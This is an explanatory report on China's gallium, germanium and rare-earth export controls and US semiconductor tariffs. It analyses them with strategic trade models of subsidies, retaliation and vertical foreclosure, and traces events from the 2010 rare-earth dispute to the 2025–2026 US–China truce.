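# China's Critical-Mineral Export Controls and US Semiconductor Tariffs: Retaliation and Competing Subsidies

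## What strategic trade theory predicts about retaliation and subsidies

Gallium, germanium and the rare earths are metals that the electronics industry needs in small quantities and struggles to replace. China produces most of the world's supply and has restricted exports since 2023. Over the same period, the United States has tightened its controls on chip technology and, since January 2026, has taxed some imported AI chips. Strategic trade theory is the study of how governments use tariffs, subsidies and export taxes to shift profits between countries when a few large firms dominate a market. Economists developed it in the 1980s, often using aircraft or memory chips as examples. Its standard models predict that governments in such a market will end up with competing subsidies that leave them all worse off. The models also include retaliation, in which a country responds to another's trade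 restriction with its own, either to punish the other country or to bargain for the restriction's removal.

### The metals and the rules

Chipmakers use gallium compounded with arsenic or nitrogen, in wafers that suit radio, laser and high-power circuits better than silicon does. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, reports that integrated circuits account for 73 percent of US consumption and optical devices such as lasers and LEDs for 26 percent, and that gallium has no effective substitute in many defence applications. Germanium goes into fibre-optic cable, infrared lenses and, alloyed with silicon, fast transistors. The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, and their largest use worldwide is in magnets, according to TrueSource Metals, a website that compiles figures on metal supply. Neodymium makes a magnet strong for its size, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps it strong when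 a motor runs hot.

China dominates gallium production because its refiners have installed the equipment to recover it, not because of its geology. The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, holds more than a million tons of gallium, but at an average of 50 parts per million, so nobody mines bauxite for the gallium. Refiners with the equipment recover it while they process the ore. Schnebele credits China with 99 percent of the world's primary output. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing between 2013 and 2016, and the United States has produced none since 1987. Chinese plants made about 900,000 kilograms in 2025 and have the capacity to make about 1.6 million a year. Germanium is also mostly a by-product, of zinc smelting, but American buyers have more suppliers to choose from. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Germanium* (2026) reports that Belgium supplies 41 percent of US imports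 and China 23 percent.

Rare earths are harder to refine than to mine, because the metals occur together and are so similar that separating them takes a long series of chemical steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* reports that China mined 270,000 tons in 2025, compared with 51,000 for the United States, and that it banned exports of its refining technology in 2023. Trade figures tend to understate US dependence on China. The United States buys rare earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but the U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) traces that material back to Australia, China and elsewhere.

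China mainly uses export licensing, which requires government approval for each shipment of a listed good. Officials can grant, delay or refuse that approval. An export ban goes further and in principle prohibits shipments to a named destination. The US chip tariff is based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security.

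### Why each country subsidises

Spencer and Brander's *Strategic Trade Policy* (2008) explains that "strategic" refers to firms whose profits depend on each other's decisions, not to military aims or an industry's importance. Brander and Spencer's 1985 model has two such firms, based in different countries, that make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each producing country's gain is therefore its firm's profit minus any subsidy its government pays. The firms are in Cournot competition, meaning that each decides how much to ship, taking the other's shipment as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total.

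In a simple example, two firms sell at a price P = a − Q, where Q is the total they ship, each unit costs c to make, and a − c = 12. A firm that expects its rival to ship q units maximizes its profit by shipping (12 − q)/2. The two firms' plans are consistent only when each ships 4 units. The price is then 4 above unit cost, so each firm earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Suppose one government pays its firm 3 for every unit exported. The firm behaves as if its costs had fallen by 3, so its best shipment becomes (15 − q)/2, where q is the rival's shipment. Neither firm wants to change its plan when the subsidized firm ships 6 and the rival ships 3. The price falls to 3 above cost, so the subsidized firm earns 6 × 3 = 18 over its costs from sales. It also receives 18 in subsidies, but that money is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, so the country's gain is 18. The other country gains 3 × 3 = 9. If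 both governments pay the subsidy, each firm ships 5, the price is 2 above cost, and each country gains 10.

| | B pays no subsidy | B pays 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A pays no subsidy | A 16, B 16 | A 9, B 18 |
| A pays 3 per unit | A 18, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

If B doesn't pay the subsidy, A gets 18 by paying and 16 by not paying. If B does pay, A gets 10 by paying and 9 by not paying. A therefore does better by paying in either case, and the same is true for B. Both pay and end with 10, although both would have had 16 if neither had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best individual choice leads to a result that both dislike. If the governments could choose any subsidy rate, each would settle on 2.4 per unit and gain about 11.5, which is better than 10 but still below 16.

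Although shipping 6 is very profitable, the firm needs the subsidy to convince its rival that it will ship that much. Against a rival shipping 3, an unsubsidised firm would rather ship 4.5, and the rival knows this. The subsidy makes shipping 6 the firm's own best choice. It works only if the government commits to it before the firms decide how much to ship, which is why Spencer and Brander put so much weight on credibility.

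The government spends 18 to raise the national gain by only 2. If taxes do enough damage elsewhere that raising 18 costs the economy more than 20, a subsidy of this size leaves the country worse off. Buyers in the third country benefit because they get 10 units instead of 8, at a lower price.

The stakes are higher when the market has room for only one producer. In Spencer and Brander's aircraft example, a lone manufacturer would earn 50, but two would lose 5 each. If Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 6 to enter, Airbus profits whatever Boeing does. Boeing therefore stays out, and Europe nets 50 after paying the subsidy. If Washington promises Boeing the same, both firms enter and both sides lose. A leading-edge chip plant, with its enormous fixed cost, looks more like this case than the smooth one in the table.

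### What repetition changes

Governments meet again, and that gives them something to lose. Suppose A and B agree to pay no subsidies, and each knows that a breach will lead to subsidies on both sides for good. A government that cheats collects 18 instead of 16 for one period, a gain of 2. In every period after that it gets 10 instead of 16, a loss of 6. Let d be the weight that it puts on next period's gains relative to this period's. The agreement holds if

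2 ≤ 6d/(1 − d), which gives d ≥ 1/4.

So cooperation survives when d is at least 1/4, meaning that next period's gains count for at least a quarter as much as this period's. This condition is easy to meet, and a milder punishment raises the threshold only slightly. If the punishment is a single period of mutual subsidies followed by a return to the agreement, d has to reach 1/3. Slow detection matters more, because if a side that cheats can benefit for two periods before the other responds, the threshold doubles to 1/2.

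Collie's (1993) general analysis of the repeated game, *Profit-Shifting Export Subsidies and the Sustainability of Free Trade*, found that free trade can last if the two countries are similar enough and patient enough. Similarity matters because a country with a very competitive firm may do better in a trade war than under free trade, in which case the threat of a trade war would not deter it. According to *Trade agreements when profits matter* (Mrazova, 2024), tariffs are a harsher punishment than subsidies.

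The simple repeated game cannot easily explain an actual trade war, because if both governments understand the threat of retaliation, neither cheats and the punishment never takes place. Actual retaliation therefore points to something the model omits. Perhaps one government misjudged the other's resolve, or the two disagreed over what counts as a breach.

### Price competition reverses the advice

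In *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986), Eaton and Grossman raised the best-known objection to the case for subsidies, which is that it depends on firms choosing quantities. If firms choose prices instead (Bertrand competition), the best policy is generally an export tax.

A small example shows the reversal. Suppose each firm sells 4 units when their prices are equal and loses one unit to its rival for every 1 by which its price is higher. Without any policy, both firms charge 4 above cost and earn 16, as before. With an export subsidy of 3, the home firm cuts its price to 2 above cost, the rival cuts to 3, and the home country's gain falls to 10. With an export tax of 3, the home firm charges 6 above cost, the rival raises its price to 5, and the home country gains 18, counting the tax revenue. The rival's country gains 25, and if both countries tax, each gains 28.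 The example exaggerates the effect because buyers take 8 units in total at any price, but the mechanism is general. A rival that competes on price follows the home firm's price up or down, whereas one that competes on quantity cuts its output when the home firm expands.

Under price competition, one country's export tax makes the rival exporting country richer, so the rival has no reason to retaliate, and buyers pay for both countries' gains. In Eaton and Grossman's model, the best policy depends on the gap between the rival firm's actual response and the response the home firm expects. If firms predict correctly, the best policy is free trade. A government therefore needs to know a good deal about how an industry competes before it can tell whether a subsidy will help or hurt.

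### When the rival depends on an imported input

China's controls fall on inputs, which the models above leave out. Spencer and Jones (1991) included them in *Vertical Foreclosure and International Trade Policy*. Their example was the memory chip market of the time. Japanese firms held about 80 percent of it and restricted exports, which forced American computer makers to cut production and raise prices, while Toshiba and NEC sold both chips and computers. Spencer and Jones studied when a firm in that position would choose vertical foreclosure, which means refusing to sell an essential input to a competitor in the finished product.

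In the model the supplier sells the finished good in the rival's home market, and it also decides what to charge the rival for the input. Each unit of the finished good needs one unit of input. Take the case where the rival cannot make the input at all, keep the same demand curve with a − c = 12, assume that the firms' other costs are equal, and let the rival's country charge a tariff of t on each finished unit that it imports. Measuring the input price r as a margin over the supplier's unit cost, the firms will ship

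supplier: (12 − 2t + r)/3

rival: (12 − 2r + t)/3

With a higher r, the supplier earns more per unit of input and weakens its rival, but the rival orders less. The supplier's profit is highest at r = (5 × 12 − t)/10.

With no tariff, that gives r = 6. The rival would ship (12 − 12)/3 = 0, so the supplier has the market to itself, ships 6 units at 6 above cost, and earns 36. With a tariff of 1, the best input price drops to 5.9 and the rival produces 0.4 units. The supplier ships 5.3 finished units, and the price rises to 6.3 above cost. After paying the tariff, the supplier keeps 5.3 on each finished unit, compared with 5.9 on each unit of input. Selling some input now earns the supplier a total profit of 30.45, compared with 30.25 if it refused.

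Spencer and Jones give no numbers, but the example matches their first proposition, which covers a rival that cannot make the input. With no tariff, the supplier refuses to sell it the input, but any small tariff on the finished good leads the supplier to sell at least a little. The tariff applies to the finished good and not the input, so the supplier can avoid it by exporting the input. They also find that the supplier's government does best in this situation by taxing both exports, the finished good more heavily, which tends to shift trade further towards the input.

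The sequel, *Trade and protection in vertically related markets* (Spencer and Jones, 1992), shows that the fall in the input price depends on the supplier having a finished-goods business to protect. In the example above, a monopolist that sold only the input would charge 3 without a tariff and 3.25 with a tariff of 1, because the tariff raises the rival's demand. The paper also suggests that a tariff on the finished good might lead a foreign government to loosen an existing restriction on the input. This result is less robust, because under price competition with linear demand the input price can rise with the tariff, although a large enough tariff still leads the supplier to sell.

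If shifting profits were the only motive, a tariff on the finished good should make the supplier more willing to sell the input. A government that responds by cutting off the input must have another motive, and the obvious candidates are punishment and bargaining. Both are plausible in the example, where the tariff of 1 costs the supplier 5.55 per period and refusing to sell the input costs it a further 0.2. A supplier that sees even a modest chance of getting the tariff removed through a short refusal should try it.

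The refusal lowers the importing country's welfare by about 1.1, counting its buyers, its tariff revenue and its own firm. But that country is still better off with the tariff and no input (20.6) than with free trade (18), so it would keep the tariff. A cut-off would force a concession only if the input mattered far more to the importer than it does in this model.

### Minerals and chips against the assumptions

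It probably does matter more for minerals. Schnebele estimates that the United States imported $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025. That is roughly the most Chinese exporters could lose in sales by refusing American buyers for a year, and the chips and radar sets that depend on the metal are worth far more. A supplier with so little to lose can threaten often. Profit-shifting also looks like a poor motive for withholding gallium metal, though a better one for withholding rare earths from foreign magnet makers, since Chinese firms make and export magnets themselves.

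The assumption of a single supplier fits gallium almost perfectly if the Chinese state is treated as the firm. Many companies produce the metal and would otherwise compete for foreign orders, but licensing lets the government restrict their exports collectively. Spencer and Jones allow for this reading by treating the integrated firm's exports as a stand-in for the restriction a government would choose. The assumption that the rival cannot make the input also holds, for some years at least, because higher gallium prices do not lead anyone to mine more bauxite and new recovery plants take time to build.

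The effect of subsidies to new mines and refineries depends on the time horizon. In the model, a fixed amount of home production makes the foreign supplier more inclined to foreclose, or refuse to sell the input. In the example, if the importing country can make at most 1 unit of the input, the tariff has to exceed 1 before the supplier will sell it anything. Home production that expands readily when the price rises makes the supplier more willing to sell, because refusing then achieves little. On this account, spare capacity is worth paying for, but a demonstration plant with a fixed output does little to encourage the supplier to sell.

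Chips fit the subsidy models fairly well. A few firms dominate, fixed costs are huge, and manufacturers commit to capacity years before they sell, which resembles competition in quantities. Gallium may be closer to competition in prices, since Chinese plants run at little more than half of capacity. Under price competition, the best policy in theory is to tax exports, and a restriction can raise the exporting country's income.

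The input model fits the chip tariff badly. It assumes that one country sells both the input and the taxed good to the other, but the advanced AI chips that Americans import come mainly from Taiwan. Refusing to sell gallium would therefore not protect any Chinese sales of those chips in the United States. The models also leave out security. They assume that both governments care only about income, whereas American chip controls deliberately give up sales to China. A government willing to give up income to hold a rival back may cut off supply even when selling would earn it more.

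## From the 2010 rare earth dispute to the gallium and germanium ban of 2024

China restricted metal exports long before it restricted gallium. In July 2010 it cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, citing illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu Islands, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later Japanese companies reported that Chinese customs had stopped clearing rare earths for Japan. Only the reported stoppage can have been a response to the collision, because the quota cut came about two months before it.

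Rare earth prices peaked in the second half of 2011, after rising by a factor of 10 for terbium and europium and 45 for cerium, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). China had raised some export taxes that January and added quotas on rare earth alloys in May. In March 2012 the United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible resource, but the WTO panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy and ruled against China in 2014. China replaced the quotas with export licences in 2015.

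### Was there an embargo on Japan?

Chinese officials denied at the time that they had embargoed rare earth exports to Japan, and some scholars still doubt that they did. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, looked for an embargo in Japanese customs records, which divide rare earths into six categories. Across four main ports, that gives 24 combinations of category and port, and a central order should have reduced imports in all of them at once. But imports rose in 46 percent of the combinations from August to September and in 41 percent from October to November. The September figure is weak evidence against an embargo, because the reported stoppage began on the 21st and ships take several days to cross. October is the better test, and imports rose in only 17 percent of the combinations (4 of 24) that month. Trade had clearly shrunk, although exporters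 running out of quota could have had the same effect.

Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, answer that industry observers in September 2010 expected the quotas to last until at least late October, and that even producers with plenty of quota left were holding back. They also object that broad customs categories mix cheap cerium with far more valuable heavy rare earths. The best evidence for a stoppage is a Japanese government survey from October 2010, described in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018). Of the 66 firms that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported difficulty importing them. About a third said that Chinese customs had denied their export licences. Firms that want government help have some reason to exaggerate, but that is unlikely to explain why all 31 reported difficulty. Customs officers probably held up shipments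 for some weeks, though unevenly. It is less clear whether China's leaders ordered them to do so.

The stoppage may have worked as a bargaining move, since Japan released the captain on 25 September, but it also drove customers away from China. Vekasi uses an index to measure how widely each country spread its rare earth purchases, with 0 meaning a single supplier. Japan and the United States were both near 0.2 from 2005 to 2009. Japan then rose to about 0.6, while the United States rose and fell back to about 0.4. Both had faced the same quotas, and Vekasi attributes the difference to political coercion. Japan also bought more than half of China's rare earth exports, so it had more to lose in any case.

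Changes in manufacturing reduced dependence on Chinese rare earths more than new mines did. The American mine at Mountain Pass reopened, shut again when its owner went bankrupt, and restarted only in 2018. Manufacturers could adapt faster. Ifri-CIGS (2012) reported that some makers of high-end glass had already replaced cerium oxide in polishing powders with materials such as zirconium.

### How manufacturers adapted

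Alfaro and colleagues measured this adaptation across manufacturing as a whole. They began by giving each industry *s* a score for its exposure to the shortage:

exposure(s) = Σ over elements e of [requirement(e, s) × complementarity(e)]

The requirement is the value of element *e* used per dollar of the industry's final sales, including what its suppliers use. Complementarity runs from 0, for an element with perfect substitutes, to 100, for one with none. An industry that needs 0.4 cents of a metal scoring 90 is more exposed (0.004 × 90 = 0.36) than one that needs 0.6 cents of a metal scoring 40 (0.24). Carmakers that rely on dysprosium in motor magnets score high relative to the amount they use. Makers of nickel-metal hydride batteries use a lot of lanthanum, but their customers can switch to lithium-ion.

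The patent data covered around 30,000 granted patents in Google's database that mentioned rare earths or related technologies. GPT-4, a language model, assigned each patent to an industry and identified those for technologies that use rare earths more efficiently or replace them. In one, the South Korean firm Daesung Electric redesigned a position sensor to work without rare earth magnets, citing the recent price rise. Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed had 7.4 percent more such patents after 2010, relative to less exposed industries in the same region. Within China, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

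For exports, the study compared 4-digit manufacturing industries in the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. The equation it estimated was, in outline,

export growth = β × exposure × (1 from 2010 onward, 0 before) + controls + fixed effects

The fixed effects remove anything constant about an industry in a given country, and anything that affected a whole country in a given year. β therefore measures how the gap between more and less exposed industries changed after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed grew its exports 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which compounds to about 3 percent over nine years. The extra growth came mainly from larger quantities, not higher prices, and was strongest in Japan and Europe. The estimate for the United States alone was positive and the one for China was negative, but both were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

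The results could instead reflect the boom in wind turbines and electric cars, which need rare earth magnets, during the same years. Alfaro and colleagues control for subsidies and for demand in each industry's main export markets, and note that the surge in patents faded after 2015, when China eased its limits. This is fairly good evidence that prices drove the patents, but weaker evidence that they drove exports. The estimates also only compare industries with one another, so an exposed industry could have lost sales because of the shortage and still appear to have gained if other industries lost more.

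### Why China's gains shrink

The same paper estimates the restrictions' effects on whole economies using a trade model in which China is the only supplier of rare earths and taxes their export. In the model, the tax makes foreigners pay three times the Chinese price, matching the average ratio of export to factory-gate prices from 2010 to 2012.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another when it becomes scarce or expensive. The estimate for rare earths against labour in transport equipment is 0.774. If the foreign price triples and nothing else changes, carmakers use 57 percent less rare earth relative to labour (1 − 1/3^0.774), but their relative spending on it rises by 28 percent (3^0.226 ≈ 1.28). China earns more from a smaller volume of exports, and its own factories can buy the metal that foreigners no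 longer buy at a lower price. In textiles, where the elasticity is 1.389, the same price rise would cut relative spending by about a third. Most of the industries that depend heavily on rare earths have elasticities below 1, so with fixed technology the tax moves a good deal of income to China.

Higher spending also makes it more profitable to invent ways of saving rare earths. When the model includes this effect, innovation in transport equipment outside China shifts towards rare earths by 19 percentage points. World demand for the metals then falls, which leaves China less to tax.

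| Change in consumption | Technology fixed | Technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |

China still gains, but only a quarter as much. Doubling the supply of rare earths, to reflect how much more the world uses now, raises the smaller figure only to 0.034 percent. The model should not count as independent confirmation of the patent result, because one of its parameters was tuned to reproduce that result.

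China's gain also depends on the tax. When Alfaro and colleagues modeled a 20 percent cut in rare earth supply without the tax, China lost along with everyone else. A profit motive therefore fits the quotas and export taxes of 2010 better than a ban, because a government earns nothing from sales it forbids.

### The licensing rule of July 2023

The next round began in late 2022, when the US Commerce Department issued rules that were meant to set back China's chip industry and make the American lead permanent, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025). Two US allies, the Netherlands and Japan, followed. On 30 June 2023 the Netherlands announced that companies such as ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, would need a licence to export some of their machines from 1 September. Japan's limits on 23 types of chip equipment and materials were due to start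 in July.

China announced its own rule on 3 July. From 1 August, exporters needed a licence from the Ministry of Commerce for eight gallium items and six germanium items, including the raw metals and compounds such as gallium arsenide and germanium dioxide. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control*, lists all 14. Exporters apply through provincial authorities. They have to state who will use the material and how, according to the South China Morning Post's *China curbs critical metal exports in retaliation for Western restrictions*.

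The ministry said the rule was necessary to safeguard national security and interests. It named no country, and the licence requirement applied to every destination. The newspaper called the rule retaliation in its headline, and the timing, one weekend after the Dutch announcement, supports that reading. But officials are unlikely to have drafted a list of 14 items that quickly. China had put both metals on a list of strategic minerals in 2016 and passed its Export Control Law in 2020. The timing is therefore good evidence of why China acted that Monday, but weaker evidence of why it had prepared the rule.

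The two explanations also overlap. Article 48 of the 2020 law allows countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests by abusing export controls, and China had just described the Dutch rules as "an abuse of export control measures". Under Chinese law, then, retaliating against chip controls is a way of protecting national security, so officials could cite national security without denying that they were retaliating.

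### The ban of December 2024

Licensing gave the ministry detailed information on who bought the metals. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) warned on 19 November 2024 that licensing also made it possible for China to tighten restrictions progressively. China's new implementing regulations, which let the ministry act when goods reach a forbidden buyer through a third country, took effect on 1 December. On 2 December the United States added 140 companies, nearly all based in China, to its list of firms subject to export controls, and limited sales of high-bandwidth memory, a type of chip that AI processors need. On 3 December China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

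China justified the ban by the metals' "dual military and civilian uses", according to an article from the United Nations University. That reason applies equally to sales to Germany or South Korea, which the ban did not affect, so it cannot explain why China singled out the United States. The date of the ban can explain that choice, and ABC News' *China bans exports of gallium and other key high-tech materials* reports that the Commerce Ministry also protested against the American list and said it would act to protect China's "rights and interests". China's motive is therefore much less doubtful than in 2010. However, the regulations were in force a day before the American announcement, which suggests that China had already prepared its response and was waiting for an occasion to use it.

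Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, find the same pattern in four cases between August 2020 and February 2025, with Chinese controls often following American ones within days. They add that American officials often chose their targets without fully anticipating retaliation. If so, the simple repeated game leaves out this kind of misjudgement.

### Shipments, losses and prices

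The Carnegie Endowment reports that licensing sharply reduced exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 but did not stop them. Buyers stockpiled the metals before the ban, which softened its immediate effect. Some Chinese metal probably still reached the United States through third countries, because a ban on one destination leaves other routes open. The editor of ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published the piece by Wang and colleagues, said American firms could divert trade as effectively as the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC do, as long as China sells to anyone abroad.

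USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates the cost of a complete stop in Chinese exports in two steps. The first subtracts stocks and spare capacity elsewhere from the lost Chinese supply, then lets the price rise until demand matches the remaining supply. The second uses tables of what some 400 American industries buy from one another to find the pattern of output closest to normal that the remaining metal allows. If only a tenth of an industry's output contains gallium, the shortage directly affects only that tenth.

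If China stopped its net exports of gallium and germanium to the whole world, US GDP would fall by $3.4 billion, with a range from $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Losing only gallium would lower GDP by $3.1 billion, and losing only germanium by $0.4 billion. These estimates overstate the effect of a ban on the United States alone. The combined loss is about 0.01 percent of the American economy, but the gallium loss is about 200 times what the country spent on imported gallium metal in 2025. The Pentagon had a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited by the United Nations University.

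The same model's price forecasts may have been too low. According to Metal Tech News (2024), it predicted that a total ban would raise gallium prices by more than 150 percent and germanium prices by 26 percent, to about 2.5 and 1.3 times their earlier levels. In spring 2026 the IEA found that European prices were around five times the Chinese level for gallium and almost three times for germanium, although China had by then suspended the ban on sales to the United States. The forecast compares prices before and after a ban, while the IEA figures compare prices in two regions. The regional gap can widen without European buyers paying more, because metal that cannot leave China pushes the Chinese price down. Even so, an almost threefold gap for germanium is hard to reconcile with a forecast rise of 26 percent.

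Alfaro and colleagues treated this kind of price gap as a hidden export tax and calculated a factor of 3 for rare earths in 2010 to 2012. By the same measure, the restriction on germanium in 2026 was about as heavy and the one on gallium was heavier. Under licensing, the money goes to exporters who obtain licences and to any middlemen who can get metal across a border, rather than to the Chinese treasury as it would with a tax. Chinese makers of gallium chips pay about a fifth of the European price for their metal, which gives them a milder version of the advantage they would get from vertical foreclosure. That advantage is probably small while their foreign rivals can still buy gallium, since critical minerals usually make up little of a finished product's price.

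## Rare earth controls and the US-China truce, 2025 to 2026

China's 2024 ban on gallium and germanium applied only to the United States, but its next major control applied to every country. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced steep tariffs on most US trading partners. Two days later, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, with immediate effect. Its *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) lists them as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

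It covers the metals and their alloys, oxides and compounds, as well as sputtering targets, the pieces of metal that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets, and neodymium magnets only if they contain terbium or dysprosium. The law firm Pillsbury reports that MOFCOM exempted electronic components made from the controlled magnets. Whether or not officials intended it, this is a mild form of vertical foreclosure, because a foreign sensor maker needs a licence to get its magnets out of China, while a Chinese competitor can export finished sensors without one.

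The announcement cites national security and non-proliferation and names no country. As in 2023, the timing suggests that China was retaliating with a list officials had probably prepared in advance. Licensing every shipment made it harder for American buyers to get the metals through third countries, but it also hurt manufacturers in Europe and India, whose governments had no part in the dispute.

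### The magnet shortage and the recovery

Chinese magnet exports dropped sharply in April and were about 70 percent lower in May than a year earlier, according to *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026). They infer from the size of the drop that exports of ordinary magnets fell too, although these needed no licence. Customs checks may explain this, because under the April rule officers hold a shipment while they question its declaration, and nobody can tell by looking at a magnet whether it contains dysprosium. Carmakers keep few parts in stock, and the IEA reports that some had to run plants below capacity or shut them temporarily.

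The dispute widened in May. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chip mid-month, and China then stopped rare earth exports entirely. Almost a third of the usual volume of magnets still left China that month, which doesn't fit a complete stop but may fit a stop in the controlled items. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June China agreed to issue rare earth licences, and in return the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions and let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China under licence. Magnet exports were soon growing at double-digit annual rates again.

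The recovery in volume may not extend to heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that includes dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The customs series counts all rare earth magnets together, so ordinary magnets could account for most of the growth. Prices suggest that heavy rare earths remained hard to get. Yttrium in Europe rose to as much as 45 times its earlier price during 2025. In spring 2026 European buyers were still paying about five times the Chinese price for dysprosium and terbium, a wider gap than the threefold one of 2010 to 2012.

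Carmakers stopped production because they could not get parts. High prices alone would not have stopped them. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. China's bargaining power comes more from supply shortages than from what it can earn on the metals.

### The October rules

The June agreement lasted about three months. On 30 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, published its "affiliates rule", which extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October China issued six notices. One added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the licensing list, bringing the total to 12 of the 17 rare earths. Others covered some industrial diamonds and battery materials, as well as equipment and know-how for refining rare earths and making magnets. Most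 of these controls were due to start on 8 November.

The most ambitious of the six was an extraterritorial rule, meaning that it applied to goods made outside China. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence from 1 December to export certain magnets, magnet assemblies and sputtering targets to countries other than China. The requirement applied if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A $200 magnet assembly would have met that threshold with 20 cents' worth of dysprosium. Pillsbury notes that the rule also covered listed items that foreign firms made with Chinese refining or magnet technology.

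MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries in which those companies held at least half the shares. The subsidiary provision was much like the American affiliates rule of nine days earlier. MOFCOM would decide case by case on licences for developing or making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer and memory chips with at least 256 layers, for the equipment and materials for those chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses.

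The rule closely mirrors US regulations, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Those regulations cover foreign goods with enough American content and foreign goods made with American technology. The United States used the second provision to claim authority over ASML's Dutch-built chipmaking machines until the Netherlands adopted similar controls. China had given itself comparable powers in its 2024 regulations, but the law firm Jones Day (2025) describes the October notice as the ministry's first detailed interpretation of them.

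American chip controls mainly restrict what China can buy, while China's rule applied to trade between any two foreign countries. ASML loses some Chinese sales under the American controls but can still supply Taiwan or South Korea without asking Washington about each machine. A Japanese magnet maker using Chinese dysprosium would have needed MOFCOM's permission to supply a German motor factory, and would have had to tell the German buyer what share of the magnet's value was controlled Chinese material. These applications and declarations would have given China detailed information about foreign supply chains. Case-by-case review is also more useful in bargaining than a flat refusal, because officials can speed up or delay a chipmaker's licences as talks proceed.

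### The truce and its extensions

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and the resulting truce began in November. China paused all six October notices and lifted its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. BIS paused the affiliates rule.

| Measure | Status under the truce | Current end of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 rules | Paused | 10 January 2027 |
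| US affiliates rule | Paused | 10 January 2027 |
| China's 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Paused | 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | In force | None |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force | None |

China gave up less than its long list of concessions suggests. Most of the October rules had not yet taken effect, while the April licensing requirements, which had stopped factories, stayed in place. So did the licensing requirements for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium, which China had introduced in February 2025. The pause on the gallium and germanium ban let American civilian buyers purchase those metals again, but only under the 2023 licensing system.

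The pauses were due to run for about a year. On 9 November 2026, China extended the pause on its October rules by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the American deadline to the same day. Most recently, on 24 November, China extended the pause on its metals ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

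A dispute over chip controls tested the truce in the fortnight between the two Chinese extensions. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against getting around US chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Two days later, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. China still extended the pause on its metals ban five days later.

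In August 2026, however, China had tightened controls on drone parts bound for the United States in response to measures by two American agencies. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists several other steps from the same day, none on rare earths. Both governments therefore kept retaliating during the truce but avoided the measures the truce had paused. Two-month renewals give neither side much certainty about the future gains that sustain cooperation in the repeated game.

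The truce also did not protect third countries from new Chinese restrictions. In January 2026 China restricted dual-use exports to Japan in a separate dispute. CSIS reports that rare earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 percent in the first two months. Japanese firms process Chinese rare earths for American defence, car and chip manufacturers, so a long dispute with Japan could eventually cause shortages in the United States as well.

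### What a long cut-off would cost

The 2025 shortage ended too soon to show the effects of a lasting one. Bogmans and colleagues model an 80 percent cut in a country's supply of rare earths, including magnets, which is roughly how dependent advanced economies are on China. Each industry in the model combines labour, domestic inputs and imported rare earths. The cut limits what industries can make and raises the effective price of the remaining supply, as a tax would if the revenue went abroad. The losses then spread to the suppliers and customers of the industries that use rare earths.

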